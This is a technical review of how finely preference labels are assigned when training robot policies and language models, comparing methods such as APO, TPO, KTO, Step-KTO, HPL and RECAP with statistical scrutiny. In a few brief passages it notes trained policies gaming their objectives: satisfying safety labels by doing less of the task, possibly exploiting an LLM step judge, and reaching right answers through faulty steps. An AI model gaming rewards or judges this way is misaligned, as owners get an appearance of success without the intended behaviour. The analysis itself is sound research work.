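Xia and colleagues tested APO on four tasks in the RoboMimic simulator, including stacking blocks and assembling parts, with 50 recorded attempts per task for preference training. In a separate test, they changed an object's position, its texture or the background. The table gives mean success rates from the version of the paper that uses the earlier name.

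| Method | What one label or comparison covers | Four original tasks | Three changed scenes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting policy | None | 40.5% | 21.3% |
| DPO | A single action, paired with an artificial mistake | 37.0% | 14.0% |
| TPO | A longer stretch, chosen by the timing of interventions | 41.5% | 19.3% |
| KTO | Unclear | 43.5% | 24.0% |
| APO | A single action | 48.0% | 28.0% |

KTO's reported mean of 43.5% doesn't match its success rates on the four original tasks, which were 48%, 52%, 46% and 32% and average 44.5%. APO matched KTO on two of the tasks and beat it by two percentage points on a third. Almost all of its lead came from the fourth, a coffee-making task, where APO succeeded 60% of the time and KTO 48%.

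The changed scenes are a weaker test for shortcuts than they appear, because Xia and colleagues first trained each method on 20 attempts with interventions in the changed scene, plus 20 demonstrations of the original task. The results therefore measure how well a policy adapts to a change it was trained on, not whether training on the original scene had taught it a stereotyped motion.

### How much chance could explain

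Every task result in that comparison is an even percentage, which is consistent with 50 trials per task, or 200 for each four-task mean. With that many trials, the standard error of the difference between two means is about 5 points, so APO leads DPO by about 2.2 standard errors, the starting policy by 1.5 and KTO by less than one. In the changed scenes, where each mean covers 150 trials, the leads are 3.0, 1.3 and 0.8 standard errors. These calculations leave out the variation between training runs, which would add to the uncertainty.

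APO and TPO differed most clearly with a different VLA, π0-FAST. On two of the simulated tasks, the starting policy succeeded in 68% and 64% of trials. TPO lowered these success rates to 48% and 52%, while APO raised them to 76% and 74%. Across both tasks combined, with 100 trials per method, APO's success rate was 3.8 standard errors above TPO's, and TPO's was 2.3 standard errors below the starting policy's.

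When a physical robot arm had to fit a square part onto a stick, APO succeeded in 17 of 20 trials (85%) and TPO in 15 of 20 (75%). If the two policies were equally good, a difference at least this large would occur in about 70% of such tests.

Across the original scene and three changed ones combined, APO succeeded in 45 of 80 trials, TPO in 36 and the starting policy in 25. APO's lead over the starting policy is 3.3 standard errors, but its lead over TPO is only 1.4. Xia and colleagues also tested two other physical tasks. If these also had 20 trials each, APO's total rises to 83 successes in 120 trials and TPO's to 67, a lead of 2.2 standard errors. APO did better than TPO in all six conditions, so it was probably the better method on this robot.

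### What made APO better

DPO also compared single actions but came last, so whether the labels apply to actions or whole trajectories doesn't explain the ranking of the methods. Xia and colleagues created DPO's rejected actions by adding random noise to the starting policy's predictions, and these artificial mistakes may have little in common with the robot's real ones. DPO's poor result suggests that labelling every action is of little use if the labelled mistakes are unrealistic.

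TPO was also at a disadvantage. Xia and colleagues selected its positive and negative examples by when interventions happened. A stretch before a takeover and a correction after it start from different situations, so if the two were paired, they broke DPO's requirement that both examples start from the same situation.

The comparison with KTO doesn't isolate the effect of label resolution under either reading of its ambiguous description. Xia and colleagues select examples by intervention timing, then "sample positive and negative trajectories" for the KTO loss. If "trajectories" means single actions, KTO and APO have labels of the same resolution, and APO's small lead measures the value of reweighting. If it means longer stretches, the two methods differ in both resolution and weighting.

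APO's labels also partly match whether the operator or the policy was in control. The policy's other actions count as desirable, which weakens the match, but a batch need not contain a fixed share of them. Some of APO's lead could therefore come from imitating the operator's style.

### Ten actions before the takeover

An intervention shows roughly when something went wrong, but a fixed window of ten actions is a crude way to identify which actions were at fault. Suppose the cup robot makes a bad grasp at step 40 and the operator takes over at step 46. The window covers steps 36 to 45, so it marks four sound reaching commands and five harmless lifting ones as undesirable along with the grasp. If the operator takes over at step 51 instead, the window covers steps 41 to 50 and misses the grasp.

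At the physical demonstrations' rate of 20 commands per second, the window lasts half a second. An operator who needs a second to notice a mistake and react would label only actions that came after it. Earlier causes, such as approaching the cup from the wrong side, could lie several seconds outside the window.

Ordinary reaching commands are sometimes wrongly labelled undesirable, but some of the effect cancels out because such commands also appear among the desirable examples. Xia and colleagues also exempt the gripper's open-or-close command from the undesirable label, since the gripper is often in the right state while the arm is in the wrong place. This avoids penalising correct gripper commands, but it also leaves closing the gripper too early unpenalised.

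Cai, Peng and Zhou (2025), in *Predictive Preference Learning from Human Interventions*, measured how far forwards in time to apply the label from one expert intervention. Their system predicts where a simulated car will go if it repeats its current action. If the expert intervenes, they train the car to prefer the expert's action to its own at the current position and at the next $L$ predicted positions. The method thus turns one judgement into several comparisons of single actions.

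A larger $L$ covers more of the dangerous situations that the policy might reach. But the expert's correction was right for the current position and may be wrong further along the predicted path. With mild assumptions and a small enough $\beta$, Cai and colleagues prove that the gap between the expert's expected reward and the policy's is at most of the order of

$$\sqrt{\epsilon+\delta_{\text{pref}}}+\delta_{\text{dist}}$$

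Here $\epsilon$ is the error left by training, $\delta_{\text{pref}}$ measures how far the assumed corrections differ from what the expert would do, and $\delta_{\text{dist}}$ measures how far the labelled situations differ from those the policy visits. Increasing $L$ raises $\delta_{\text{pref}}$ and lowers $\delta_{\text{dist}}$. In the driving simulator, success rose as $L$ increased from 2 to 4 steps (0.2 to 0.4 seconds), then levelled off and fell. The best value for a robot arm could be quite different, but the result suggests that the length of APO's window needs testing for each task.

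The same experiments show that with action-level labels, it matters which actions are rejected. With an automated expert, the full method reached a success rate of 81%. When Cai and colleagues replaced the rejected actions with random ones, the success rate fell to 38%, slightly below the 42% from imitating the expert without preferences. DPO with artificial mistakes also performed poorly in Xia and colleagues' experiment, which fits this pattern.

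### Trajectory labels copied onto actions

An engineer can also train on single actions without collecting any action-level judgements. Verma, Kulur and colleagues (2026) did this in *PREFINE* to make simulated robots safer. They started with a policy that earned high rewards but often broke a safety limit. They divided recorded trajectories into safe and unsafe by total cost, and trained on 100 safe and 20 unsafe ones.

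Recordings rarely contain the matched pairs of actions that DPO needs, so PREFINE pairs each recorded action with an alternative sampled from the current policy in the same situation. It labels the recorded action as the better of the two if it came from a safe trajectory, and the alternative as better if the trajectory was unsafe. An additional term trains the policy to imitate the actions in safe trajectories.

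Many of these comparisons must be wrong, because a safe trajectory can contain risky actions and the policy's alternative may be safer. Yet the alternatives have little effect at first. When training starts, the policy equals the reference, so every comparison has the same coefficient. If training treats the sampled alternative $a'$ as fixed data, its average contribution is zero:

$$\mathbb{E}_{a'\sim\pi_\theta}\big[\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(a'|x)\big]=\nabla_\theta\int\pi_\theta(a'|x)\,da'=0$$

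The integral equals 1 for any policy, so its gradient is zero. The remaining gradient raises the likelihood of every recorded action from safe trajectories and lowers the likelihood of every recorded action from unsafe ones. In effect, PREFINE begins by copying each trajectory's label onto all its actions. The alternatives affect the update only once the coefficients differ.

Verma and colleagues labelled behaviour as safe or unsafe according to its cost. During training, they tracked how often the label for the recorded behaviour differed from the label for the policy's alternative in the same states. This mismatch rate fell from about 70% to 62% on HalfCheetah, a simulated running robot, and from about 54% to 38% on Walker, another simulated robot. The rates were higher when the alternatives came from other recordings where possible, falling from about 90% to 75% on HalfCheetah and from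 about 75% to 60% on Walker.

By this definition, a mismatch isn't necessarily an error, although Verma and colleagues treat mismatches as label noise. If a recorded action is safe and the alternative is unsafe, the marks differ and the comparison is correct. If both are safe, the marks agree, but the comparison still ranks one above the other. Only some of the mismatches have the preference backwards, so the figure of 62% doesn't mean that 62% of the labels were wrong.

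PREFINE cut violations sharply. On a scale where costs below 1 are within the limit, cost fell from 8.01 to 0.15 on HalfCheetah and from 9.81 to 0.03 on Walker. Reward also fell, from 0.99 to 0.86 on HalfCheetah and from 0.93 to 0.75 on Walker. The trained policy stayed within the limit on 11 of 12 tasks.

Both parts of the loss contributed on HalfCheetah. Imitating the safe trajectories alone left the cost at 4.10. Preference learning without the imitation term reduced the cost to zero, but the reward fell to 0.28. This policy satisfies the safety labels mainly by doing less of the task, which is a shortcut if the owner also wants the robot to run. On some other tasks, imitation alone was enough. In one group of five, it kept the cost within the limit on four, the same number as PREFINE.

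The experiment shows that a trajectory's label can be useful when a loss applies it to each action. It provides no evidence about labels that differ between actions in the same trajectory, because PREFINE gives all of a trajectory's actions the same label.

### Labels for stages

Several recent experiments use segments of an attempt, and their results favour finer feedback more consistently. *STARE-VLA* (Xu, Zhai and colleagues, 2025) divides an attempt into stages such as reaching, grasping, carrying and placing. Rules based on the positions of the gripper and object mark where each stage ends. The loss compares two attempts stage by stage, so a bad placement no longer counts against a good grasp. It compares a stage only if both attempts completed the previous one.

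The table combines their results with those of Xia and colleagues. The last column gives results for the stage-level method in the first four rows and for APO in the last two.

| Starting policy and simulator | Before | TPO | Finer labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA, SimplerEnv | 41.7% | 43.9% | 51.6% |
| OpenVLA, ManiSkill3 | 15.0% | 18.0% | 20.8% |
| π0.5, SimplerEnv | 57.1% | 53.6% | 60.5% |
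| π0.5, ManiSkill3 | 25.6% | 22.6% | 27.7% |
| OpenVLA, RoboMimic | 40.5% | 41.5% | 48.0% |
| π0-FAST, two RoboMimic tasks | 66.0% | 50.0% | 75.0% |

The finer method did better in every row. TPO helped OpenVLA slightly and made the two newer policies worse. One possible reason is that a stronger policy makes fewer mistakes in a failed attempt, so lowering the probability of the whole attempt penalises more good actions. The experiments don't test this explanation. However, TPO did raise π0-FAST's success rate on a physical task from 85% to 90%.

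Most of the stage-level gain for OpenVLA in SimplerEnv came from one task that requires precision, stacking a green block on a yellow one. Success on that task rose from 22.7% with TPO to 43.7%, while the average on the other three tasks rose only from 51.0% to 54.2%. Better credit assignment would produce this pattern if stacking attempts often go well until the final placement.

Xu and colleagues also changed more than the unit of comparison. Their rules use exact positions from the simulator, which are additional information. Their version of TPO averages the log-ratios over an attempt, whereas GRAPE sums them. They also subtract a cost $\ell$ from each stage's score, such as the gripper's average distance from the object. For a preferred stage $w$ and a rejected stage $l$, the loss becomes

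$$-\log\sigma\big(\beta(q_w-q_l)-\beta\lambda(\ell_w-\ell_l)\big)$$

where $q$ is the stage's average log-ratio and $\lambda$ sets the weight of the cost. The costs come from recorded behaviour and don't depend on the policy, so they can't change the direction in which a given pair pushes the policy. They change only the size of the push. In this formula, a preferred stage with a much lower cost gets a smaller push, because the sigmoid is already closer to saturation. That seems at odds with the stated aim of rewarding degrees of success, and it makes the stage-by-stage comparison the more likely source of the gain.

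Training on offline preferences of either kind worked much less well than reinforcement learning in these simulators. An earlier method that let OpenVLA practise in SimplerEnv reached 92.5%, compared with 51.6% for stage-level preferences. Letting the model make new attempts probably matters more here than labelling old attempts in finer detail.

Stage-level credit can also improve reinforcement learning. *Temporal GRPO* (Zhou, Gao and colleagues, 2026) compares attempts separately at each stage. Suppose a robot must grasp a cup and put it on a shelf. In eight attempts, it grasps the cup six times and puts it on the shelf twice. An algorithm that compares only final outcomes gives every action in the six failed attempts an advantage of −0.58, including the four successful grasps.

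When the stages are scored separately, each successful grasp gets +0.58 and each failed one gets −1.73. The placing stage is scored only across the six attempts that reached it, so the two successes get +1.41 and the four failures get −0.71. An attempt that grasps the cup and then drops it now gets a positive score for the grasp and a negative score for the drop.

With matched training budgets, this raised average success on a set of two-armed tasks to 75.8%, 7.0 points above the best competing method. The improvement was between 6.2 and 8.3 points at every task length. The method detects completed stages from the simulator's internal state during training, so training on a physical robot would need another way to detect them. *TGRPO* (2025) instead combines an advantage for each step with one for the whole trajectory. It reached 91.0% success on ten simulated tasks, compared with 86.4% for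 imitation.

### Changing mainly the resolution

Of the robot studies, *Learning Quality-Controllable Robot Policies with Iterative Hindsight Relabeling* (2026) comes closest to varying only how finely behaviour is labelled, and its results favour trajectory-level labels. It trains a policy with a quality label as an extra input, then sets that label to the best quality when the robot acts. One version gives each trajectory a single label, another labels each step from a score that covers the eight steps on either side, and a hybrid uses both.

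After nine rounds of training on the Square task, trajectory labels gave 84.3% success, step labels 48.0% and the hybrid 71.0%. On Transport, a harder task, the success rates were 13.3%, 3.7% and 4.0%, in the same order. All the labels came from automatic scores, so the difference can't be due to more careful human judging.

The comparison still isn't perfectly controlled. The labels divide scores into quartiles, and for step labels the study computed the boundaries separately for each of ten parts of the attempt. The policy also receives the label as an input, whereas a KTO loss uses the label to raise or lower an action's probability.

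A label based on a short window also does not measure advantage. A reach may score well over 17 steps but leave the gripper badly placed for the next grasp. If that grasp fails, only the trajectory-level score includes the failure. Finer labels may have performed worse here because they ignored the later consequences of each action. Labels based on a learned estimate of future success could avoid this problem.

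Trajectory-level comparisons can also assign credit to the wrong steps. *Freeform Preference Learning for Robotic Manipulation* (2026) examined a reward model trained on binary preferences between attempts. In one attempt at setting a table, the predicted reward jumped near the end, although the robot completed no major part of the task then.

The paper's remedy is to have annotators make several kinds of judgement about each pair of attempts, naming the qualities they compare. For a task of putting toast on a plate, 295 pairs of attempts produced over 1,477 comparisons. Each judgement took about half as long as a single overall preference, because annotators could make several judgements from one viewing of the videos. Feedback can therefore become more informative without covering shorter stretches of time.

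*A Controlled Study of Models, Skills, Feedback, and Curriculum in Agentic Robotics* (2026) suggests that the best level of detail for feedback depends on how clearly a failure reveals its cause. AI agents used feedback on a robot's attempts to revise its policy. When the robot had to hang up a tool, feedback on whole attempts led an agent to keep changing the final reach, although the error came earlier, and the robot succeeded in only 7% of new trials. Feedback on each skill, which included the result of every meaningful step, exposed the earlier error and raised success to 90%.

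Feedback on whole attempts was enough for the robot to reach 90% when packing syringes. A syringe lying across the container's opening showed directly what had gone wrong. The finest feedback, which covered individual motions, left out mistakes in perception and other decisions that didn't involve movement.

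## What do experiments on language models show about the two kinds of label?

Researchers who train language models to reason call labels on final answers outcome supervision and labels on single steps process supervision. *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (Uesato, Kushman and colleagues, 2022) reported the first comprehensive comparison of the two on a language task. By 2023, researchers had 800,000 human labels on the steps of mathematical solutions, and a reward model trained on step labels solved 78% of a sample of problems from MATH, a benchmark of competition problems.

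That work used step labels mainly to train reward models. In Step-KTO, Lin and colleagues put step labels directly into the KTO loss. This comes closest to testing what action-level labels add to trajectory-level ones, though it doesn't test action-level labels on their own.

### Step labels added to KTO

Step-KTO adds the trajectory-level and action-level KTO losses together. The trajectory-level label records whether the final answer is right, and each action-level label records whether one step of reasoning is right. If a solution reaches the right answer through a wrong step, the trajectory-level loss raises the probability of every step, while the action-level loss lowers the probability of the wrong step. The KTO baseline uses only the trajectory-level loss.

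A simple rule checks the final answers, and a language model, Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, judges the steps using a reference solution. In each round of training, the model being trained writes eight solutions to every problem, and Lin and colleagues train it on at most two correct and two incorrect ones. The table gives the percentage of problems solved on three sets of competition mathematics, with KTO's score first and Step-KTO's second.

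| Model | MATH-500 | AMC23 | AIME24 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, three rounds | 60.6 → 63.2 | 35.0 → 47.5 | 16.7 → 16.7 |
| Llama-3.1-70B, one round | 75.6 → 76.2 | 55.0 → 60.0 | 13.3 → 16.7 |
| Llama-3.3-70B, one round | 78.6 → 79.6 | 60.0 → 70.0 | 20.0 → 30.0 |

Two of the test sets are small, so the percentages make some of the gains look larger than they are. With the 8-billion-parameter model, Step-KTO solved 19 of the 40 problems on AMC23 and the other version solved 14. Both solved 5 of the 30 on AIME24. On MATH-500, Step-KTO solved 316 problems and the other version solved 303. If the two models' answers were independent, the leads on AMC23 and MATH-500 would be 1.1 and 0.8 standard errors. The real uncertainty is probably somewhat smaller because both models attempted the same problems. Step-KTO did better in eight of the nine comparisons and tied in the other, and this consistency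 is more persuasive than any single gap.

After the first round, each model writes its own solutions, so the two methods learn from different attempts. The first round is therefore the fairer comparison for the 8-billion-parameter model, and its results are mixed. Step-KTO scored higher on MATH-500 (59.4% to 56.2%) and AIME24 (13.3% to 6.7%), but lower on AMC23 (22.5% to 32.5%).

The step labels also came from a 70-billion-parameter judge, which can detect mistakes that an 8-billion-parameter student can't, so some of the gain may come from the judge's greater mathematical ability rather than from labelling individual steps. When the student was the same model as the judge, the gain on MATH-500 was only 0.6 points, although a stronger student also has less room to improve.

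Labelling steps did not always work better than labelling answers. Lin and colleagues also ran Step-DPO, which finds the first wrong step in a solution and pairs it with a correct continuation. After one round of Step-DPO, the model solved 56.8% of MATH-500, about the same as with KTO using answer labels alone. A version of DPO that compares whole solutions and adds an imitation term reached 58.2%. Step-DPO also discarded questions for which eight attempts produced no correct continuation, so its training data was different.

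### Wrong steps behind correct answers

A model can earn a good outcome label by reaching the right answer through faulty reasoning, which the label was not meant to encourage. Lin and colleagues measured how often this happened on MATH-500 by asking another model, QwQ-32B-Preview, to find the first error in each solution with a correct final answer. Before preference training, 27.3% of the 8-billion-parameter model's correct answers contained a wrong step. After three rounds, the share fell to 21.1% with KTO and 19.9% with Step-KTO.

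Most of the improvement therefore came with outcome labels alone. The remaining 1.2-point difference between KTO and Step-KTO is about 0.4 standard errors. About 64 of KTO's 303 correct answers contained a wrong step, compared with about 63 of Step-KTO's 316, so Step-KTO's share is lower mainly because it solved more problems with sound steps.

The measurement depends on the judge's accuracy. If QwQ catches 80% of flawed solutions but also finds an error in 10% of sound ones, the true shares would be about 15.9% and 14.1%, a slightly larger gap than the measured one. This correction assumes that the judge's error rates are the same for both models. They may not be, because Step-KTO trained its model to satisfy a language model's judgement of each step, and a policy can learn to exploit such a judge.

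A wrong step is not always a shortcut, since the model may have made a mistake and corrected it later. A more direct test for shortcuts would be to change the numbers in a problem and check whether the same method still gives the right answer.

Uesato and colleagues found much larger differences in some of their comparisons. They trained a 70-billion-parameter model on primary-school word problems and had people check the steps behind its correct answers. After training on its own solutions, filtered by final answer, the model made errors in the steps behind 19.8% of its correct answers. After training to imitate human solutions, it made such errors in 11.4%. The two methods gave nearly the same rate of wrong final answers, 23.5% and 22.3%. A written solution contains far more information than a set of good-or-bad marks, so the gap in step errors is mostly evidence for the value of demonstrations.

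Another test by Uesato and colleagues isolates the effect of the labels better, because the same policy wrote all the answers. This policy, already trained on human solutions, wrote 96 answers to each problem, and a reward model helped to choose one. When the reward model was trained on outcome labels, 4.4% of the chosen answers with a correct final result contained a wrong step. When it was trained further on human step labels, the figure was 3.5%. They checked 200 correct answers per model, so the difference is about two solutions.

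One reason for the small difference is that the outcome-trained reward model had learned to judge steps. Its training data labelled every step of a solution by whether the final answer was correct, but its predictions agreed more closely with human labels for the steps than with these outcome labels. In short arithmetic problems, a wrong step usually makes the final answer wrong, so spotting invalid steps is a good way to predict the outcome. Uesato and colleagues warn that the effect may be specific to this dataset, but it fits Jia and colleagues' theorem that outcome labels can suffice when the data cover enough situations.

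### Groups of actions in long tasks

A mathematical solution may have half a dozen steps, but an agent that operates a website or a simulated household can take dozens of actions. In *Solving the Granularity Mismatch*, Gao, Sun and colleagues (2025) trained such agents with Hierarchical Preference Learning (HPL), which combines DPO on whole trajectories, single-step decisions and short groups of actions in one loss.

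One experiment compared HPL with two earlier methods, ETO and IPR. ETO pairs an expert's whole trajectory with a worse one by the policy. IPR works at the level of steps. At each step of the expert's trajectory, the policy tries its own action and then finishes the task. All three methods started from a model trained to imitate GPT-4o's demonstrations. With a 7-billion-parameter model, the average score over household tasks, online shopping and database queries was 63.47 for ETO, 63.82 for IPR and 67.28 for HPL.

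The near-tie between ETO and IPR looks like evidence that labels on single actions add nothing. But IPR's loss does not compare single actions. For a decision at step $t$, it is

$$-\log\sigma\Big(\beta\sum_{j\ge t} r^{w}_j-\beta\sum_{j\ge t} r^{l}_j\Big)$$

where $r^w_j$ and $r^l_j$ are the log-ratios of the expert's and the policy's actions. Each sum runs to the end of the attempt. If the decision comes at step 3 of a ten-step attempt, the comparison covers eight actions, and all of them share one coefficient. The method removes the shared opening from the comparison but leaves the credit for everything after the decision unresolved. At the first step it is the same as a comparison of whole trajectories.

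The group-level loss sums over only a few actions. It compares a group of the expert's actions, such as walking to a sink and cleaning an apple, with a group of the same length that the starting policy produced from the same point. It is the only part of HPL that limits a comparison to a short stretch of behaviour, and removing it hurt performance more than removing either of the other DPO losses.

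HPL beat IPR by 3.5 points, far more than the variation between training runs (standard deviations of about half a point). However, HPL also uses a curriculum that starts with short groups whose outcomes clearly differ, then adds longer groups and closer comparisons. In a separate test, HPL scored 67.81 with the curriculum and 65.30 without it. IPR scored 63.82, so the curriculum seems to account for more than half of the lead, and the group comparisons and the combination of losses for the rest.

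The gains were largest in the longest tasks. In the household simulator, which allows 30 turns, success in familiar rooms was 82.6% with HPL and 73.1% with IPR. In the other two environments, which allow ten turns, no score rose by much more than 1.5 points. We would expect this pattern if finer comparisons help with credit assignment. The exact boundaries of the groups seem to matter less. The best version of HPL used GPT-4o to divide the trajectories by meaning, but cutting them into blocks of three actions still gave an average of 66.29.

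The preferred group of actions in each pair always comes from the expert, so the policy could lower its loss by copying the expert's style, as with human corrections of a robot. ETO and IPR also use the expert's behaviour as the preferred example, so this weakness doesn't explain HPL's lead. But it does make the comparisons less like judgements of whether each group of actions was good.

#### The bias and variance proposition

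Gao and colleagues also give a theoretical argument for groups. For any tolerance $\epsilon$ between 0 and 1, they propose a group length

$$k=\left\lceil\log_\gamma\frac{(1-\gamma)\,\epsilon}{2\beta R_{\max}}\right\rceil$$

and state that the group-level loss then satisfies

$$\text{Bias}_{\text{group}}\le\min\{\text{Bias}_{\text{traj}},\text{Bias}_{\text{step}}\}+\epsilon$$

$$\text{Var}_{\text{group}}\le\frac{C\log(1/\epsilon)}{T}\min\{\text{Var}_{\text{traj}},\text{Var}_{\text{step}}\}$$

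$T$ is the length of the trajectory, $R_{\max}$ is the largest reward and $C$ is a constant. The discount factor $\gamma$, which is below 1, shrinks a reward for each step of delay. According to the proposition, short groups are nearly as accurate as whole trajectories and much less noisy.

The bias bound relies on discounting to make everything after the group unimportant. In the experiments, the only reward comes at the end of the task, and Gao and colleagues say that $\gamma$ should be close to 1. With their $\beta$ of 0.3, a maximum reward of 1 and a tolerance of 0.1, the formula requires groups of 637 actions when $\gamma$ = 0.99. Even when $\gamma$ = 0.9, it requires 39 actions, more than any task in the experiments takes. The proof also uses a score for each group, based on the rewards that arrive within it. In these experiments, every group except the last would score zero, so the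 score can't show which of two earlier groups is better.

The proof of the variance bound treats groups from one trajectory as independent because they don't overlap. But groups can affect each other without overlapping. For example, an agent that picks up the wrong mug in one group of actions starts the next group holding it. The proof's formulas also don't support the claim that group-level training has lower variance than step-level training. For $N$ trajectories, the proof shows that the step-level variance is at most of the order of $1/(NT)$, while the group-level variance is of the order of $k/(NT)$. Those rates give groups no advantage, and an upper bound on the step-level variance can't establish that the group-level variance is lower.

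The experiments are therefore better evidence for group-level comparisons than the proposition is. Comparing several groups from each trajectory may still be less noisy than comparing whole trajectories once, because it provides more training examples.

### Tests for each function in a program

When an answer is a program, tests can label its parts without a human or a language model as the judge. *Function-Level Execution Feedback for Code Preference Optimization* (Nechnech, Kim and colleagues, 2026) treats each function as a step and runs tests on it. Its method, Step-KTOder, uses the same kind of combined loss as Step-KTO.

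Nechnech and colleagues use a 32-billion-parameter coding model to split a reference solution into functions and write tests for each one. They keep only the tests that the reference solution passes, then remove the code inside the functions and have the model being trained fill it in eight times. To label a function that this model wrote, they insert it into the reference program and run its tests, so a mistake elsewhere in the model's code can't affect the result. The outcome label comes from the original tests for the whole program.

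For the KTO baseline, Nechnech and colleagues use the same programs and outcome labels but discard the function labels. Both methods therefore train on the same attempts, which was not the case in Step-KTO's later rounds or the robot comparisons of GRAPE and APO. However, the way they selected attempts favours the function labels. When several attempts at a problem failed, they preferred to keep one that mixed correct and faulty functions, so whole-program KTO has to penalise a good deal of correct code.

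The table shows results for a 3-billion-parameter model on the two hardest benchmarks. A program counts as a conflict if it passes its original tests but one of its functions fails, or if it fails its original tests but all of its tested functions pass.

| Labels used in training | BigCodeBench Hard | LiveCodeBench |
|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 10.1% | 10.0% |
| Whole programs (KTO) | 11.5% | 11.6% |
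| Functions only | 10.0% | 11.2% |
| Both | 12.8% | 12.7% |
| Both, with conflicts masked | 11.5% | 11.9% |
| Both, with a language model judging the functions | 9.5% | 11.2% |

Adding function labels to KTO improved the score on BigCodeBench Hard by 1.3 points, which Nechnech and colleagues report as a relative gain of 11.3%. The benchmark has 148 problems, so the model solved 19 instead of 17. The score rose in all three training runs with different random seeds, from an average of 11.3% to 12.8%. This makes a lucky training run a less likely explanation, but the benchmark is still small. Two other models, with 1.5 and 6.7 billion parameters, improved by 0.4 to 0.7 points on the two hard benchmarks. On easier benchmarks, the methods scored almost the same.

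The function labels located faults well. Nechnech and colleagues took failing programs that had both sound and faulty functions and replaced the faulty ones with reference code, which repaired 74.9% of the programs. Replacing the same number of randomly chosen functions repaired 32.9%, and replacing functions that had passed their tests repaired 1.2%.

Yet training on function labels alone did slightly worse than training on whole-program labels alone. That comparison comes closest to replacing one kind of label with the other. Function tests can miss errors. In one problem about matching pairs of shoes, the only test for a function used an empty list, so a wrong solution received positive labels for all its functions, while the whole-program label correctly marked it as wrong.

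The combined loss also separates good functions from bad ones less sharply than its description suggests. For example, a failing program might have four functions, of which only the last is faulty. With $\beta$ = 0.1 and all weights equal to 1, the whole-program term initially lowers the probability of every function with a coefficient of 0.025. The function-level term averages over the four functions, so it raises each sound one with a coefficient of 0.006 and lowers the faulty one with the same coefficient. The totals are −0.019 for each sound function and −0.031 for the faulty one, so the sound functions still lose probability at first, though 40% less strongly. The balance may shift later in training, because the whole-program term sums more log-ratios and its gradient can shrink sooner.

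Masking the conflicts removed nearly all of the benefit. This is surprising if better credit assignment caused the gain, because failing programs that mix sound and faulty functions don't count as conflicts, so their labels should have remained useful. The new tests may instead have helped by finding bugs that the original tests missed, in which case the benefit came from more thorough testing rather than from finer labels. In one scheduling problem, for example, a program passed the original tests although one function underestimated the time required. An experimenter could separate the two explanations by giving KTO a single label per program that also takes the new tests into account.

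Accurate function labels were essential. When GPT-5.4 mini predicted whether each function would pass its tests, it was right about 94.1% of the functions that failed but only 52.2% of those that passed. The model trained on these labels therefore learned to avoid much correct code, and it scored lower on BigCodeBench Hard than the starting model. Step-KTO also used a language model as its judge, but gave it a reference solution. These two results don't show how accurate a judge needs to be.

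### One label for a long search

Trajectory-level labels can also help in tasks much longer than solving a mathematical problem. *Bathys* trained web-search agents whose attempts often lasted about 50 rounds of reasoning and tool use, and gave each attempt a single label. To be labelled desirable, an attempt had to be complete and reach an answer that the evidence supported. Attempts that gave wrong answers, timed out or searched needlessly were labelled undesirable.

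On 200 questions from BrowseComp, a benchmark of facts that are hard to find online, KTO improved the agents while DPO made them worse:

| Agent | Before preference training | DPO | KTO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 billion parameters | 53.5% | 49.5% | 57.0% |
| 27 billion parameters | 65.0% | 63.5% | 66.5% |

KTO answered 15 more questions correctly than DPO with the smaller agent and six more with the larger one. These leads are about 1.5 and 0.6 standard errors if the answers were independent. KTO's gains over the starting agents were less than one standard error. It is encouraging that KTO came out ahead for both agents, but the evidence that it improved accuracy at all is weak.

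KTO also made timeouts more common, although they were labelled undesirable. They rose from 9.5% to 20.0% of attempts for the smaller agent and from 15.5% to 26.0% for the larger one. *Bathys* links KTO to a preference for self-checking. If careful checking was common in the desirable attempts, one label per attempt would have reinforced all of it, including checks that added nothing. An action-level label could have marked a redundant search as undesirable within a successful attempt. No experiment in the project tested this explanation.

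The next stage of training used reinforcement learning on new attempts, and every part of an attempt shared credit for the final result. Even with this coarse feedback, the larger agent's timeouts fell to 4.5% and its accuracy on the same questions rose to 75.5%. However, its accuracy on a Chinese version of the benchmark fell from 75.8% to 72.0%, so the improvement was not general.

These results are evidence that long tasks don't always need action-level labels. They don't show that trajectory-level labels work better, because *Bathys* trained no agent on action-level labels.

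## How can action-level labels be derived from trajectory outcomes?

Suppose a team records 1,000 robot attempts of fifty actions each, and a person needs five seconds for each judgement. Marking each attempt as a success or failure takes under an hour and a half, while marking each action takes about 69 hours. Several methods avoid the longer job by computing action-level labels from the outcomes. Some train a model to predict success, some combine the outcomes with the record of who was in control, and others restart an attempt partway through to see how often it succeeds.

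### A learned judge of progress

RECAP trains a model to predict success. Physical Intelligence, the robotics company that developed the method, announced it in *π∗0.6* (2025), and a conference paper with the same title (Amin, Aniceto and colleagues, 2026) describes it in full.

A person first marks each attempt as a success or failure. Every step gets a reward of −1, except the last, which gets 0 if the attempt succeeded and a large penalty if it failed. A network called the value function, $V$, takes the camera images and the instruction and learns to predict the total remaining reward. In a successful attempt, this total is minus the number of steps left.

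The method then estimates each action's advantage by looking $N$ steps ahead:

$$A_t=\sum_{k=t}^{t+N-1} r_k + V(o_{t+N})-V(o_t)$$

where $o_t$ is the observation at step $t$ and $r_k$ the reward at step $k$. Suppose the value function predicts that 20 steps remain. If it predicts 8 after ten more steps, the advantage is −10 − 8 + 20 = +2, because the robot made faster progress than expected. If the robot fumbles and the prediction rises to 25, the advantage is −15.

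Actions whose advantage is above a threshold are labelled positive, and the rest negative. Corrections by a human operator are always labelled positive. The policy receives the label as text, either "Advantage: positive" or "Advantage: negative". It learns to imitate all the recorded actions, good and bad, with the label as an extra input that is sometimes omitted during training. When the robot works on its own, the label is always set to positive.

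KTO uses desirability labels to lower the probability of undesirable actions, whereas RECAP teaches the policy to associate such actions with the word "negative". RECAP also doesn't need log-ratios, which are hard to compute for policies like π∗0.6. These policies generate motions by flow matching, which doesn't readily give the probability of an action.

By Bayes' rule, asking for a positive action changes the policy's probabilities to

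$$\pi(a|o,\text{positive})=\pi(a|o)\,\frac{P(\text{positive}|o,a)}{P(\text{positive}|o)}$$

The earlier policy chooses a tilted grasp 50% of the time, a pinch 40% and a centred grip 10%. If 90% of centred grips have a positive label, against 10% of the others, RECAP raises the centred grip's probability to 50%. The tilted grasp falls to 28% and the pinch to 22%, which keeps their ratio at five to four. In this idealised case, RECAP avoids the squeezing that can occur when a loss lowers the probability of a bad action. But it can't raise the probability of a grip that never appears in the data.

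#### Lookahead and threshold

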